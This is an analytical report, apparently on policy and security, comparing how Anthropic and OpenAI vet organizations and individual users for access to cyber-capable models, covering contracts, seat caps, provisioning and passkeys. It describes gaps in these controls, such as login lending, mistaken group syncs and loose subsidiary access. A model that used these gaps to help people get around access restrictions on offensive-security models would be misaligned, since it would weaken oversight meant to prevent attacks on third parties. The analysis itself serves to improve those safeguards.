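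The length of exposure depended partly on whether the warning reached someone who could act on it. GitGuardian found the first xAI key during the two months it was online, but at first told only the employee, and the key kept working. After the OpenCode breach, Anthropic revoked the suspect keys within about two days of the known intrusion.

Public cases likely overrepresent misuse that providers missed, because a provider that quietly blocks a stranger's access has little reason to announce it, whereas a journalist or security firm that finds a leak usually wants to publish. The large number of outsiders in the last column therefore doesn't prove that providers are bad at detecting misuse. Public cases are also not enough to estimate what share of outsiders with access a provider detects, or how many nobody notices.

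## What an organization promises and who counts as part of it

A provider checks that an applicant is a real organization and confirms the identity of the person who applies. It relies on the organization's assurances for most of the measures that would keep other people from using the model, such as background checks on staff. The contract makes the organization responsible for anyone who uses its access, but the public terms don't make clear whether some contractors and subsidiaries may use it.

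### Applying to Anthropic

Suppose the bank wants Red Team Access so that its staff can attack its own systems with Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic accepts one application per organization, which an owner or administrator of the account must submit. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, other employees shouldn't apply separately, because administrators can designate seats for them. The identity check therefore covers one person at the bank, who may never use the model.

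The administrator signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal and gives the bank's legal name, address and business registration number. They also need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. They describe what the team does and how it will use Claude, add the evidence for their tier and accept the program's terms. They can't change the application after submitting it. If Anthropic rejects it, the bank can reapply after seven days.

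Anthropic asks organizations to state that they have the required security controls (self-attestation). Defense Access requires multi-factor login, such as a password plus a code, and API keys that are replaced at least every seven days. Red Team Access requires phishing-resistant multi-factor login, accounts at the company's email domain, organization-controlled devices, background checks, and limits on outbound network traffic. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

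Anthropic can confirm a few of these statements from its own systems. Its Console, the website where customers manage API access, keeps a workspace inactive until its API key settings meet the tier's rules. Anthropic can't check the bank's personnel files in the same way. It doesn't ask applicants to submit background check results, and its public instructions don't specify what a check must cover. An IT administrator might attest in good faith that the bank screens its staff, without knowing that the personnel department doesn't screen contractors.

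Anthropic asks for much better evidence of the organization's security work. An in-house red team, which attacks its own employer's systems to find weaknesses, must prove that the organization runs a serious security program. Acceptable proof is a current ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 Type II document, both of which involve outside auditors, or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. The team must also show its competence through members' professional certifications, public work such as conference talks, or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up at the source and usually rejects screenshots and LinkedIn profiles.

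These documents identify few of the people who will use the model. The bank must give the team's name, lead and approximate headcount, but not a list of members. If the bank proves its competence with a redacted report, the application might name only the lead and the administrator. A testing firm can qualify with a recent credit in the CVE catalog, the public list of known software flaws. Such a credit is good evidence that somebody at the firm can find vulnerabilities, but it reveals little about the other testers.

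A small testing firm without a CVE credit or formal accreditation needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and proof of a recent job. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorized to test critical systems and explain what they can't do under Red Team Access. Anthropic doesn't say whether its joint review with the US government covers individual team members.

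### Applying to OpenAI

At OpenAI, any employee can start an application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. One approval covers both the API and ChatGPT accounts. Persona, an identity verification company, then emails the contact on the form to verify the business, and OpenAI separately checks eligibility and suitability. In the August version of the form, OpenAI also told applicants to expect an ID check. Reviewers may ask about the organization's security skills, planned work and workspace, but unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't publish a list of accepted evidence.

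After OpenAI approves a customer, it tells the customer to confirm the approved users, workspace and models. OpenAI may therefore know more about the intended users than Anthropic does, although its guide doesn't describe checking each user's identity. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the extra information the company collects won't prevent all misuse.

| Requirement | Anthropic | OpenAI |
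|---|---|---|
| The organization exists | Checked | Checked through Persona |
| Applicant's identity | Checked with photo ID, sometimes a selfie | Checked with ID |
| Applicant's authority | Checked: only an owner or administrator can submit | Administrator's role checked; internal approval attested |
| Security work | Described by the applicant; supporting evidence reviewed in the upper tiers | Described by the applicant; OpenAI may ask for more |
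| Permission for each test | Attested by in-house and government red teams | Promised in the contract |
| Multi-factor login | Attested | Not mentioned |
| Short-lived API keys, or none | Attested, and enforced in the Console | Not mentioned |
| Background checks | Attested in the two upper tiers | Not mentioned |
| Organization-controlled devices | Attested in the two upper tiers | Not mentioned |
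| Single sign-on | Attested for Specialized Access | Required for Daybreak Red |

"Not mentioned" means that OpenAI's public guidance for enterprise applicants doesn't list the requirement. OpenAI may still ask about it during the review, and it requires customers to have their security setup verified before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

Self-attestation has some value even when nobody checks it, because it makes the applicant look at the list of controls and gives the provider grounds to remove a customer whose statement was false. Inspecting every applicant's devices and personnel records would be impractical in such a fast-growing program. But the provider will probably discover a false statement only after something has gone wrong.

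### OpenAI's participant addendum

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum sets out the special duties of approved customers and supplements their ordinary contracts. OpenAI published it with the application form in August 2026, under the program's older name. Its main term, "Approved Access Credentials", means the organization's ID, API keys and the specific user IDs that OpenAI has approved for permitted work.

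The customer may give access only to its own personnel who have a valid need for it. The customer is responsible for everything anyone does with the credentials. It may not make them available to third parties, and it needs OpenAI's written consent to share or sell access to the model's capabilities. As written, the consent exception seems to apply only to capabilities. If so, OpenAI could allow a security firm to deliver results to clients, but the firm still could not give them its credentials.

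The definition applies less clearly to someone who joins later. If OpenAI approved 12 user IDs in the spring and the bank's administrator adds a thirteenth person in the fall, OpenAI may never have approved that person's ID. Under the onboarding guide, a workspace owner can assign access to "approved users and groups", but the guide doesn't specify whether OpenAI has to approve each new member of a group.

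Customers must also report material changes to the information in their application, and failing to do so is a material breach of the contract. If the bank described an in-house team and later handed the work to a contractor, it would probably have to tell OpenAI. Customers must notify OpenAI immediately if they know of, or reasonably suspect, unauthorized access or use. This duty covers an approved employee who uses the model for an unapproved purpose, as well as a stranger with a stolen key.

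OpenAI can respond in any way it considers necessary, including demanding more documents, imposing new conditions, or suspending or ending access without a refund. The customer must also indemnify OpenAI, which means paying its costs if a third party makes a claim over use of the credentials that violates the addendum. If someone attacks a hospital with the bank's key and the hospital sues OpenAI, the bank might have to pay even if the attacker stole the key. This is because the clause covers "any use" in violation of the addendum and isn't limited to cases where the customer was at fault. Government bodies that can't legally accept this clause are exempt.

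The ordinary contract caps liability at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but exempts indemnities from that cap. The addendum removes all the ordinary limits on the customer's liability under the addendum, so OpenAI could also claim its own losses without the cap.

By late November, OpenAI had changed the title of the form to *Request Daybreak Access*, and it may have changed the addendum too. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, contain no separate rules for Daybreak. OpenAI's November guidance keeps the main limits on sharing that its *Trusted Access for Cyber* had in June. It restricts access to approved internal users and rules out resale and access for outside customers. In June, OpenAI told customers to reserve a whole organization or workspace for internal security work, but they can now usually use a separate project within an existing API organization.

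### Users and affiliates in the ordinary contracts

The ordinary contracts allow a much wider range of users because businesses often build public products on these models. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement defines an end user as anyone who accesses the services under the customer's account or uses the customer's applications. End users may include consultants, agents, students, the customer's own customers and employees of the customer's affiliates. An affiliate is any entity that controls the customer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner.

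The addendum is narrower because it limits access to the customer's own personnel. An arbitrator would probably apply it instead of the general definition, since it deals specifically with restricted access. But neither document defines "personnel", so it can be unclear whether someone who qualifies as an end user of the bank's ChatGPT account also has a right to use Daybreak there.

The Services Agreement also prohibits customers from sharing login credentials between users and limits each account to one person. Two approved engineers at the same company who share a login therefore break the ordinary contract, even though no third party is involved. OpenAI kept the ban on shared logins in the version for US government buyers that the General Services Administration approved in April 2026.

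Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* use "Users" to mean the customer's own customers and end users. The terms make the customer responsible for all activity under its account, but they don't define affiliates or expressly forbid employees from sharing a login. The version dated June 17, 2025 was still in place on October 21, 2026, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms* on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such contracts.

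Anthropic may address these points in the terms that applicants accept in the portal. Its *Service Specific Terms* provide for extra terms in its trusted access programs, but its public legal index doesn't list those for the Cyber Verification Program. Approved customers can download their own copy. Outsiders can compare Anthropic's help pages and ordinary contract with OpenAI's addendum, but they can't tell whether Anthropic has privately settled a question that seems open.

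Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement*, which covers a different program, explicitly allows a partner's affiliates to take part if they follow the agreement, and the partner remains fully liable for them. Membership in that network doesn't give anyone the right to use or resell Anthropic's models, so a subsidiary can't rely on it for access to Mythos.

### Contractors and testing firms

A freelance analyst might join the bank's security team for six months and work on a bank laptop with a bank email address. OpenAI's ordinary definition of an end user includes consultants, and its onboarding guide describes internal use as the work of the customer's "own authorized team". Both support treating the analyst as part of the bank. But the analyst runs a separate business, and the addendum doesn't mention contractors in its general rules.

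The freelancer with a named account probably counts as personnel, but the bank would be safer with OpenAI's written confirmation. The addendum's extra terms for government work mention contractors, who may use the model only to support the approved project. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI names contractors when it wants to include them, so the freelancer isn't covered. That argument seems weak, because those terms concern outside companies that serve a government mission, not one person who joins a team.

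Anthropic's rules depend less on the analyst's employment status. Everyone the bank adds must meet the security requirements of its tier, so a freelancer who works on a personal laptop can't use Red Team Access. A freelancer with a bank laptop and a background check may qualify if they belong to the team named in the application. The bank has much freedom to decide who belongs, because it gave Anthropic only an approximate headcount.

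OpenAI requires more detail from its own subcontractors. Under its *Professional Services Security Measures*, a subcontractor must submit a staffing plan identifying its personnel at least 15 days before an engagement starts. These workers may handle customer data and OpenAI's own systems, so the risks differ. Still, the rule suggests that a provider could also require Daybreak customers to submit lists of names, though the delay would be a serious problem for a team that needs outside help during an attack.

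The bank's engineer also emailed a script to the analyst at the outside testing firm. This case is easier because the firm is a separate company, so OpenAI's ban on giving credentials to third parties applies. Anthropic says the testing firm should apply for itself, but only under Red Team Access, so it is less clear what a bank with Defense Access should do about an outside firm that helps it respond to attacks.

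The firm's own membership doesn't automatically cover work for the bank, which counts as external use and needs separate approval. The target review time is two weeks for Red Team Access and about one week for a managed service, but Red Team reviews are currently taking longer, so a new applicant should expect to wait at least three weeks. This is mostly a one-time delay, because Anthropic approves each service rather than each client.

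OpenAI allows work on systems the customer doesn't own if the customer has explicit permission. A bank employee could therefore test a supplier's software with the supplier's consent. But OpenAI excludes security services offered externally, so a testing firm with ordinary Daybreak access couldn't sell the supplier the same test. The firm would have to apply to OpenAI's partner program.

### Subsidiaries and foreign owners

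The bank's insurance subsidiary can use OpenAI's ordinary services in the bank's workspace, under the same organization ID, or sign its own order form and receive a separate workspace. If it shares the bank's workspace, the bank is liable for what the subsidiary does there. The addendum, however, limits access to the personnel of the "Customer", meaning the entity named in the application, and the insurer's employees work for a different legal entity, even if they sit in the same office. OpenAI could reasonably treat a shared security department as the bank's personnel, but the addendum leaves this unclear.

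Anthropic ties its approval to an account rather than to a corporate group. If the insurer has its own Claude account, the bank's approval doesn't carry over and the insurer has to apply. Approval also doesn't carry over between the bank's own Claude and Console accounts, which count as separate organizations. The public rules are less clear about insurance staff who already have accounts in the bank's approved organization. Internal use covers the code and systems of "your own organization", but Anthropic doesn't explain on its help page whether this includes a subsidiary's systems.

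A strict rule requiring each subsidiary to apply separately would prevent a small approved company from spreading access across a large group that nobody has reviewed. But many groups have one security team that protects every subsidiary. If that team couldn't use the model on an insurance subsidiary's code without another application, the insurer would have weaker protection for a mostly formal reason. The provider could address this by asking the applicant to list the subsidiaries whose staff and systems it wants to include.

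Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes organizations whose ownership puts them under the control of jurisdictions where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, such as China, wherever those organizations operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. Anthropic introduced the rule because companies were avoiding its regional restrictions through subsidiaries in other countries. It argues that the law in those regions can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its employees want.

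Ownership is harder to calculate through a chain of companies than for a single owner. Suppose a company in an unsupported region owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Germany. Multiplying the stakes gives 36%, which is below the threshold, but the parent still controls the German firm through the holding company. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how to calculate indirect ownership, but its broader wording about control suggests that the German firm is excluded.

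The rule concerns the company's owners, so it could keep a majority-owned subsidiary out of the Cyber Verification Program, but it doesn't restrict whom an approved bank can hire. Anthropic can enforce it only if it knows who owns the applicant. It doesn't tell applicants to prepare ownership records, although it may identify the owners when it verifies the business.

### Clients of security firms

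A security firm's client is not an approved user under either company's rules. The client can benefit from the firm's use of the model but normally can't operate it. Anthropic's usual commercial terms, by contrast, let customers build products for their own users.

Besides the managed service, in which only the firm's staff run the model, Anthropic defines two types of product. In a constrained product, clients use software the firm built for defensive work but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts constrained products only under Defense Access and with data retention. Any other product for clients, including one that lets them prompt the model, is unconstrained, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for those.

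The firm has to register each service or product separately. It must provide a security contact, name the company officer who signs off, and accept an additional contract, the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. Serving clients without approval is grounds for removal from the program.

OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* offers similar routes. Partners can add the model to a product with limited workflows and selected outputs, or provide a managed service in which their own trained staff operate the model. Cloudflare, for example, uses the model's analysis to rank weaknesses and propose patches. OpenAI selects its partners, and expressing interest doesn't guarantee admission.

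These categories define who may prompt the model more clearly than what a client may receive. A penetration tester often has to prove that a flaw is real by including working attack code in the report. If the model wrote that code and an employee reviewed it, the code might count as part of a finished deliverable. The client would then have the most dangerous part of the output without using the model. Forbidding such code would make some reports less useful, because the client's engineers need it to confirm that their repair works. Anthropic's public description of a managed service doesn't specify how much of this material a firm may deliver.

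### Customers of cloud platforms

Customers who buy the model through a cloud company still need the provider's approval. For example, OpenAI must approve customers who use Daybreak on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's customers link their cloud account to an Anthropic organization and run a command or create a special role to show that they administer the cloud account. They can link up to 10 Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts or Google Cloud projects during the application. This procedure is good evidence of who controls an account, but not of who uses it.

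Anthropic's rule is looser for cloud accounts than for separate Claude accounts, because an approved organization can link another cloud account later without a new application. If the bank linked an AWS account that the insurer's engineers use, those engineers could gain access without the insurer having applied, even though a separate Claude account for them would have needed its own approval. The bank would still have to follow its tier's rules on who may use the model. But Anthropic doesn't say in its instructions whether the linked account may belong to a subsidiary, so whoever administers both accounts may end up deciding.

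Buying access through a cloud company also adds another contract. Anthropic requires these customers to follow the cloud company's policies as well as its own, and it disclaims responsibility for the cloud platform. For Daybreak on Bedrock, OpenAI's addendum supplements a special Bedrock agreement instead of the usual Services Agreement. Staff there may reach the model through an AWS login that OpenAI didn't issue or approve, so the addendum's definition of "Approved Access Credentials" may not cover that login. The ban on sharing the model's capabilities probably still prohibits sharing it.

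### Reporting misuse and risking suspension

A customer that follows OpenAI's reporting rule may lose access to the model as a result. If a bank discovers that an engineer lent a login to a contractor, it has to notify OpenAI immediately. OpenAI may then suspend access for the whole bank, including security staff who did nothing wrong. Anthropic's ordinary terms require prompt notice when a customer believes that its account "has been compromised". That clearly covers theft, but a manager might not consider a login compromised if an employee lent it willingly.

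The fear of suspension could discourage reporting. Suppose the bank expects a 20% chance of suspension if it reports the engineer. If it stays silent, it thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI will find out, and that OpenAI would then certainly suspend it. A bank that cared only about keeping the model would stay silent, because that halves its risk of suspension. If OpenAI suspended only 5% of customers that reported themselves, reporting would be safer. The indemnity also gives the bank a reason to report, since it may have to pay for any harm the contractor does while the bank stays silent.

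A customer can also reduce what it has to report by not checking for misuse. OpenAI requires a report only once the customer knows of misuse or reasonably suspects it, and a bank that never reviews its access records will find fewer reasons to suspect it.

There is still a good case for giving the provider broad power to suspend access. When the report arrives, neither side may be sure whether the contractor only ran an approved scan or passed the login to someone else. An attack on a third party could do far more damage than a few days without the model, and the provider may have to act before it has all the facts. A customer that could always expect another chance would also have less reason to prevent sharing.

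OpenAI's ordinary agreement shows how a provider could limit the disruption. When one user breaks the rules, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that user's account, and suspends it itself if the customer doesn't do so promptly. If a security emergency requires a wider suspension, OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to keep it narrow and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. The addendum gives OpenAI wider discretion and makes no similar promise. Anthropic says it may "review, narrow, or withdraw" program access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, but it hasn't publicly committed to reviewing or narrowing access before withdrawing it.

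Under a better rule, the provider could disable the affected credential at once but would promise not to suspend the whole organization for a minor case that it reported promptly. The promise wouldn't apply to customers that hid misuse or let it happen repeatedly. Some customers would describe serious misuse as a minor mistake, but providers would probably hear about more cases than they do when every report puts the whole organization's access at risk.

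## Limiting access to named people

A customer has fewer incidents to report if only a short list of people can use the restricted model. Anthropic and OpenAI both give administrators tools to keep such a list, but the list often depends on the system the customer uses for all its other workplace accounts. An error in that system can give the wrong person access or leave a former employee on the list.

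### How a person gets access

Suppose the bank hires a penetration tester who needs Claude Mythos 5.2. The IT department creates an account for the tester in the bank's identity provider, a system such as Okta or Microsoft Entra that stores staff accounts and checks logins. It then uses that system to give the tester access to Claude. When the tester opens Claude, single sign-on sends them to the bank's login page, and Anthropic receives confirmation that the login succeeded.

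Logging in and belonging to the organization are separate steps. Anthropic's *Set up JIT or SCIM provisioning* describes three ways to become a member. By default, an administrator invites each person. With just-in-time provisioning, anyone the employer has assigned to Claude becomes a member at their first login. With directory synchronization, which uses the SCIM standard, Claude regularly copies additions and removals from the employer's directory. Team plans don't offer synchronization.

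On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, the tester, even as a member, gets the restricted model only if an owner attaches the Cyber Verification Program to a custom role and gives that role to one of the tester's groups. If those groups come from the bank's directory, anyone who can edit them there, possibly a help-desk employee who has never heard of the program, can give people the model without opening Claude's settings.

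Two groups with the same name can cause a similar problem at OpenAI. Suppose a workspace owner at a bank creates a ChatGPT group called "Security", adds six analysts and gives the group access to Daybreak. The bank then starts syncing its directory, which has its own "Security" group. According to OpenAI's *SCIM Integration FAQ*, the directory takes control of the existing group's membership. If the directory's group includes the front-desk guards, they could get access to Daybreak too.

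Synchronization can also spread membership across affiliated companies. Unless the customer maps directory groups to particular organizations, Anthropic adds every assigned user to all the Claude organizations under the same parent. If the bank and its insurance subsidiary were set up this way, the insurer's staff would become members of the bank's organization. They would still need the right role to use the restricted model, but one wrong group assignment would give them that role.

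### How a person loses access

When the tester leaves, the bank removes them from the identity provider. What happens next depends on how the tester became a member.

| Set-up | After the employer removes the person from the app in its directory | What an administrator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, by invitation | The person stays on the member list | Remove the person by hand |
| Claude, just-in-time | The person can't log in but keeps the seat | Remove the person by hand |
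| Claude, synchronized | Claude removes the person, usually within minutes of the directory's update | Usually nothing |
| ChatGPT, synchronized | ChatGPT removes the person, often after 30 to 40 minutes | Remove anyone whom an administrator added by hand |

Synchronization is the best of these methods for a large organization because nobody has to remember a second step. It can still be too slow when someone is dismissed. Microsoft Entra sends changes only every 40 minutes, and Anthropic warns that processing them can take several hours when its systems are busy. An administrator who is worried about a departing tester should therefore remove the tester in Claude first. Anthropic's *Managing members on Team and Enterprise plans* says this ends access immediately.

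The administrator also has to update the directory. With just-in-time provisioning, someone removed only in Claude becomes a member again at their next login. In ChatGPT, the next synchronization may restore anyone still assigned to the app in the directory. Suspending a person's account in the identity provider may not remove that assignment.

Anthropic makes an exception for an organization's Primary Owner, the one person with the highest level of control. Synchronization doesn't remove this person, even if the directory no longer lists them. The exception prevents a faulty update from locking the whole company out, but someone has to hand over the most powerful account manually. If the bank requires single sign-on for the Primary Owner's email domain, it can at least stop them from logging in.

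Blocking a person's logins may not stop programs that person has already authorized. GitHub's *About SCIM* warns that, for customers without synchronization, authorized tokens keep working after a former member's session has expired. OpenAI manages API and ChatGPT access separately, so the bank should check both when a tester leaves.

### Anthropic's workspaces and roles

Anthropic issues the program to an organization as a grant, which an administrator then assigns. For API customers, Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes creating a workspace, adding the approved users and attaching the grant to it. Enterprise customers use a custom role instead, and the built-in roles don't include the grant.

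Anthropic allows up to 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access, all from the team named in the application. Defense Access has no default limit. Because it covers everyone on a Team plan, the only way to exclude a colleague is to leave them out of the organization, which also stops them from using Claude there for ordinary work.

Anthropic advises customers with several access tiers to treat each grant like any other privileged access. It suggests giving Specialized Access only to people whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access, and giving most employees no grant. The advice is sensible, but for Defense Access the administrator decides how strictly to follow it.

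### OpenAI's roles and project switches

Daybreak stays off after OpenAI approves an organization. For ChatGPT and for Codex users who sign in with ChatGPT, a workspace owner checks that both tiers are off in the workspace's default settings, then turns on the approved tier for a specific role. The change takes about ten minutes. Each API project has its own switch.

The workspace's default tool access matters because employees may join without an invitation. OpenAI's *Managing your tenant in Admin Console* explains that automatic account creation is on by default in a new customer's first eligible Enterprise workspace. People who join this way get the default tool access. If an owner turned on Daybreak in the default settings instead of for one role, anyone who joined with a bank email address could get it.

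A project owner can't turn on Daybreak for an API project, but once it is on, they can give more people access. Under the standard roles described in OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, project owners can add members, and those members can create their own keys. OpenAI also automatically makes every organization owner an owner of each new project, whether or not they do security work. The bank should therefore review the list of project owners as carefully as the list of testers.

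An organization's tier can also change what its less privileged users get. With Daybreak Blue, GPT-6 Astra normally keeps its standard safeguards. But OpenAI says a user with only Blue can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra if the organization has approval for Red. An administrator who chose Blue for a group before the Red approval might not realize that the same setting can now reduce refusals for that group. GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't work this way, because Red must be enabled for the request.

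Customers must require single sign-on in every organization or workspace where they use Daybreak Red. People invited from other email domains, such as outside contractors, used to be able to log in another way. OpenAI now applies the requirement to new external members unless a workspace owner exempts them, but some existing members kept an exemption when the rule changed. OpenAI doesn't explain in its Daybreak instructions whether a Red customer may allow such exemptions, so an owner should look for old ones before assuming that everyone uses the bank's login.

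### What happens at the seventy-sixth seat

In Anthropic's Console, every organization administrator counts as a seat in the two upper tiers, even if that person never uses the model. Suppose the bank has Red Team Access, with 8 administrators and 68 testers who aren't administrators. That makes 76 seats, one more than the cap of 75, so every workspace loses its program access until the bank is back within the cap.

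The bank can have at most 67 other testers if it has 8 administrators, or 73 if it has 2. Under Specialized Access, 8 administrators would leave 17 of the 25 seats for everyone else.

The problem may have started outside the testing team. If the bank is using exactly 75 seats, promoting someone in finance to administrator cuts off the testers. The bank can avoid this by giving the finance employee the narrower billing role, which Anthropic's *Admin API* lists separately. A tester who left last month could also put the bank over the limit. With just-in-time provisioning, former employees keep their ordinary seats until someone removes them, and they probably still count toward the program's cap if they remain in its workspace.

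The rule gives the bank a good reason to remove old accounts and appoint fewer administrators. Fewer people can then add users or weaken settings, and a manager can realistically recognize every name on a list of 75. But having fewer administrators makes it harder to reach one in an emergency.

Suppose the team has filled its 75 seats and needs another specialist during an attack. All the testers lose access if an administrator adds the specialist without first removing someone, but everyone keeps working if a tester lends the specialist a login, because the count doesn't change. The best solution is to replace someone who is off duty with the specialist, provided the specialist belongs to the named team. That takes only a few minutes, though lending a login is quicker.

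A milder rule could enforce the same limit, although an automatic cutoff is hard to ignore and Anthropic may have found that customers don't act on warnings. Anthropic could refuse to add the seventy-sixth user without cutting off the other 75. When a promotion causes the excess, it could give the bank a day to correct the count. It could also offer a few emergency seats that expire after 24 hours and notify Anthropic whenever someone uses one. This would probably reduce login sharing more than a strict cap, because a team under pressure would have a quick, permitted alternative.

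The cap limits how many people have access at once, but not the total over time. If the bank replaced 10 of its 75 users with new people every month, 185 people would have had access by the end of a year (75 + 11 × 10). This rotation could be legitimate in a large testing department. Anthropic's public instructions include no limit on replacements, although everyone must still belong to the named team.

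OpenAI's public guidance for Daybreak doesn't mention a comparable cap. OpenAI does warn ChatGPT Enterprise customers that it may deactivate a workspace or suspend an account if they misuse seat assignments in violation of their agreement.

### What a seat proves

A request from a named seat is good evidence that the organization assigned an account and that someone logged in to it. If the organization requires single sign-on, the request is also evidence that someone passed its login check. That check may be strict, for example accepting logins only from company laptops.

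The provider still doesn't know who is at the keyboard, because the tester may have logged in and then let a colleague use the open session. The provider also doesn't know who reads the answers. If the tester shares their screen in a video call, a dozen people might watch the model write working attack code, and the provider would see only one approved user. Many such calls would be ordinary teamwork, so banning them all would be unreasonable.

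An administrator can check whether a ChatGPT member is currently allowed to log in without single sign-on, but OpenAI notes that this setting doesn't show how the person logged in previously.

Named seats still discourage sharing. A tester who lends a personal login has to explain whatever the borrower does with it, and may lose their job, as the NSA employee who helped Snowden did. Named seats also help the employer investigate, because it knows whom to ask first.

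### Service accounts and AI agents

Named seats don't suit nightly scans that run under service accounts. OpenAI's *Manage service accounts with Terraform*, a guide to setting up accounts with an automation tool, calls a service account "a nonhuman identity owned by a project". The account can have its own keys and permissions, and it appears on the project's member list alongside human users.

Old access is easier to miss with a service account because the account doesn't depend on one person's job. If the engineer who created a Claude service account key leaves, the key keeps working until it expires, someone disables it, or someone archives the account. A program has no departure date to prompt a review, so the bank needs another prompt, such as requiring a named owner to renew the account every few months.

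If 30 engineers can start the bank's scanner, all their requests can arrive under one service account unless the scanner sends an identifier for each engineer. When one tester starts 20 AI agents under a personal login, all the agents' requests carry the tester's name, even if the tester read none of them beforehand.

Narrower permissions solve only part of this problem. By default, a service account's key can read and change everything in its OpenAI project that the API can reach. OpenAI's automation guide shows how to limit the account to requesting model responses. That would protect the project's files if someone stole the key, but the thief could still use the restricted model.

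For a service account, the bank should therefore control who can start the program and what they can ask it to do. As with relaying, a scanner that returns a fixed report gives an unvetted colleague much less power than a chat tool with the same permissions. OpenAI tells new Daybreak customers to name the person who will run their first workflow and the person who will review it. Customers could do the same for every later program.

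Anthropic's instructions count administrators toward its seat caps but don't specify whether service accounts count too. If they don't, a bank with 75 users could give hundreds of colleagues access to the model through a program without exceeding the cap. If they do, the bank loses a human seat for each program, which gives engineers a reason to run everything through one shared account.

### Who should check each person

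Under both companies' enterprise programs, the customer's administrator usually chooses the users. The provider could instead check each person's identity before giving them access. OpenAI already does this for people who apply on their own. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they go through a government ID check and must also log in with a physical security key.

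For enterprise customers, OpenAI says it may verify the organization instead of each individual. An administrator may therefore be able to give a bank employee access to Daybreak Red by adding them to a group, while an independent researcher has to prove their identity to get the less powerful Daybreak Blue. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), an analyst pointed out the same gap in OpenAI's earlier ID check for API customers, which verified organizations but not their individual users.

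The best argument for relying on the administrator is that they know things the provider doesn't. They can find out whether the tester works on the security team, who supervises them and when their contract ends. A passport check reveals none of this. The administrator can also act within minutes, and employees don't have to give identity documents to another company. However, the administrator may approve whoever a manager suggests, and a dishonest administrator could add a friend.

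A provider's check would make it harder to add someone under a false name. It could also let the provider recognize the same person at different customers, such as a contractor who lost access at one bank for lending out a login and then turned up at another. When OpenAI introduced ID checks for its newest models in 2025, Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* said one aim was probably to tie each developer to a single client organization. A strict limit of one organization per person would be a mistake, though, because many honest consultants work for several clients.

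Checking each user would also cause errors and delays. Suppose the 2,000 organizations in Daybreak had 20 users each. The provider would have to check 40,000 people, and if 1% of them failed by mistake, 400 legitimate users would lose access. OpenAI removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access because of a technical fault in its verification process, then asked them to reapply without guaranteeing approval. A bank could cope if one tester lost access, but it would be much more serious if the whole team lost access during an attack.

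Individual checks are probably worth the trouble for Specialized Access, where each organization has at most 25 users and Anthropic already reviews applications in depth. They make less sense for Defense Access, which has no default user limit and a two-day target for decisions. Under Specialized Access, Anthropic could let a new person start work once the administrator vouches for them and complete the ID check within a few days. That would add little delay in an emergency.

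An ID check can also give a provider false confidence. It shows who held the account on the day of the check, but the holder can lend the login a month later. The borrower's requests would then arrive under a verified name, and the provider might examine them less carefully.

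## Tying credentials to devices and machines

A list of named users can be accurate even when the wrong person is using one of the logins. A password works for anyone who knows it, so a bank's penetration tester can give it to a contractor over the phone. Device binding prevents such copying because the credential works only with a secret key held in a particular piece of hardware, such as a laptop's security chip or a small USB device. Binding is harder to use with automated programs, which often run on shared servers. For these programs, Anthropic and OpenAI rely more on credentials that expire within minutes or hours.

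### How a device proves that it holds a key

Suppose the tester registers a USB security key with an online service. The chip inside creates a pair of linked keys. The private key never leaves the chip. The service stores the public key, which can check signatures but can't produce them. Each login then has four steps:

1. The service sends a random number that it has never used before.
2. The tester touches the device and enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint.
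3. The chip signs the number, together with the website's address, using the private key.
4. The service checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the number is the one it just sent.

Someone who records the signature can't use it to log in later, because the service sends a different number each time. A fake login page can't collect a usable signature either, because the key pair works only with the website where the tester registered it. Security specialists call this kind of login phishing-resistant.

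A passkey is a key pair for logging in this way. A hardware-bound passkey stays on one device. With a synced passkey, a phone maker or password manager copies the private key through its cloud service to the owner's other devices. Syncing protects people from losing their accounts when a phone breaks, but it also means that another person can sometimes get the key.

### Passwords and passkeys in the NIST guidelines

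The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats the two kinds of passkey differently in its 2025 digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4. The guidelines define three authentication assurance levels (AALs) for federal agencies. AAL2 requires more than one factor, such as a device plus a fingerprint. *Syncable Authenticators*, an appendix to the guidelines, allows synced passkeys at AAL2 under certain conditions. It excludes them from AAL3, which requires a private key that nobody can export.

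| Login method | How a second person could get in | Highest NIST level |
|---|---|---|
| Password alone | Learn the password | AAL1 |
| Synced passkey | Receive a copy, if the product allows sharing, or borrow a device | AAL2 |
| Hardware-bound passkey | Borrow the device and its PIN, or have the owner log in | AAL3, if it meets the other requirements |

Sharing a synced passkey doesn't require any technical skill. According to NIST, some products let users share passkeys with other people, and some encourage it as a safer alternative to sharing passwords. Some products require the two devices to be close together, while others are less restrictive. An employer can largely prevent this sharing by managing its staff's devices, but a public website can't. NIST therefore tells agencies to assume that members of the public may have shared any synced passkey.

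The login standard for passkeys includes a "backup eligible" flag, which indicates whether the private key can be copied to another device, and a second flag, which indicates whether it has already been copied. A provider could use the first flag to reject every synced passkey. But the user's own device or software sets that flag and might report it incorrectly.

### Device attestation

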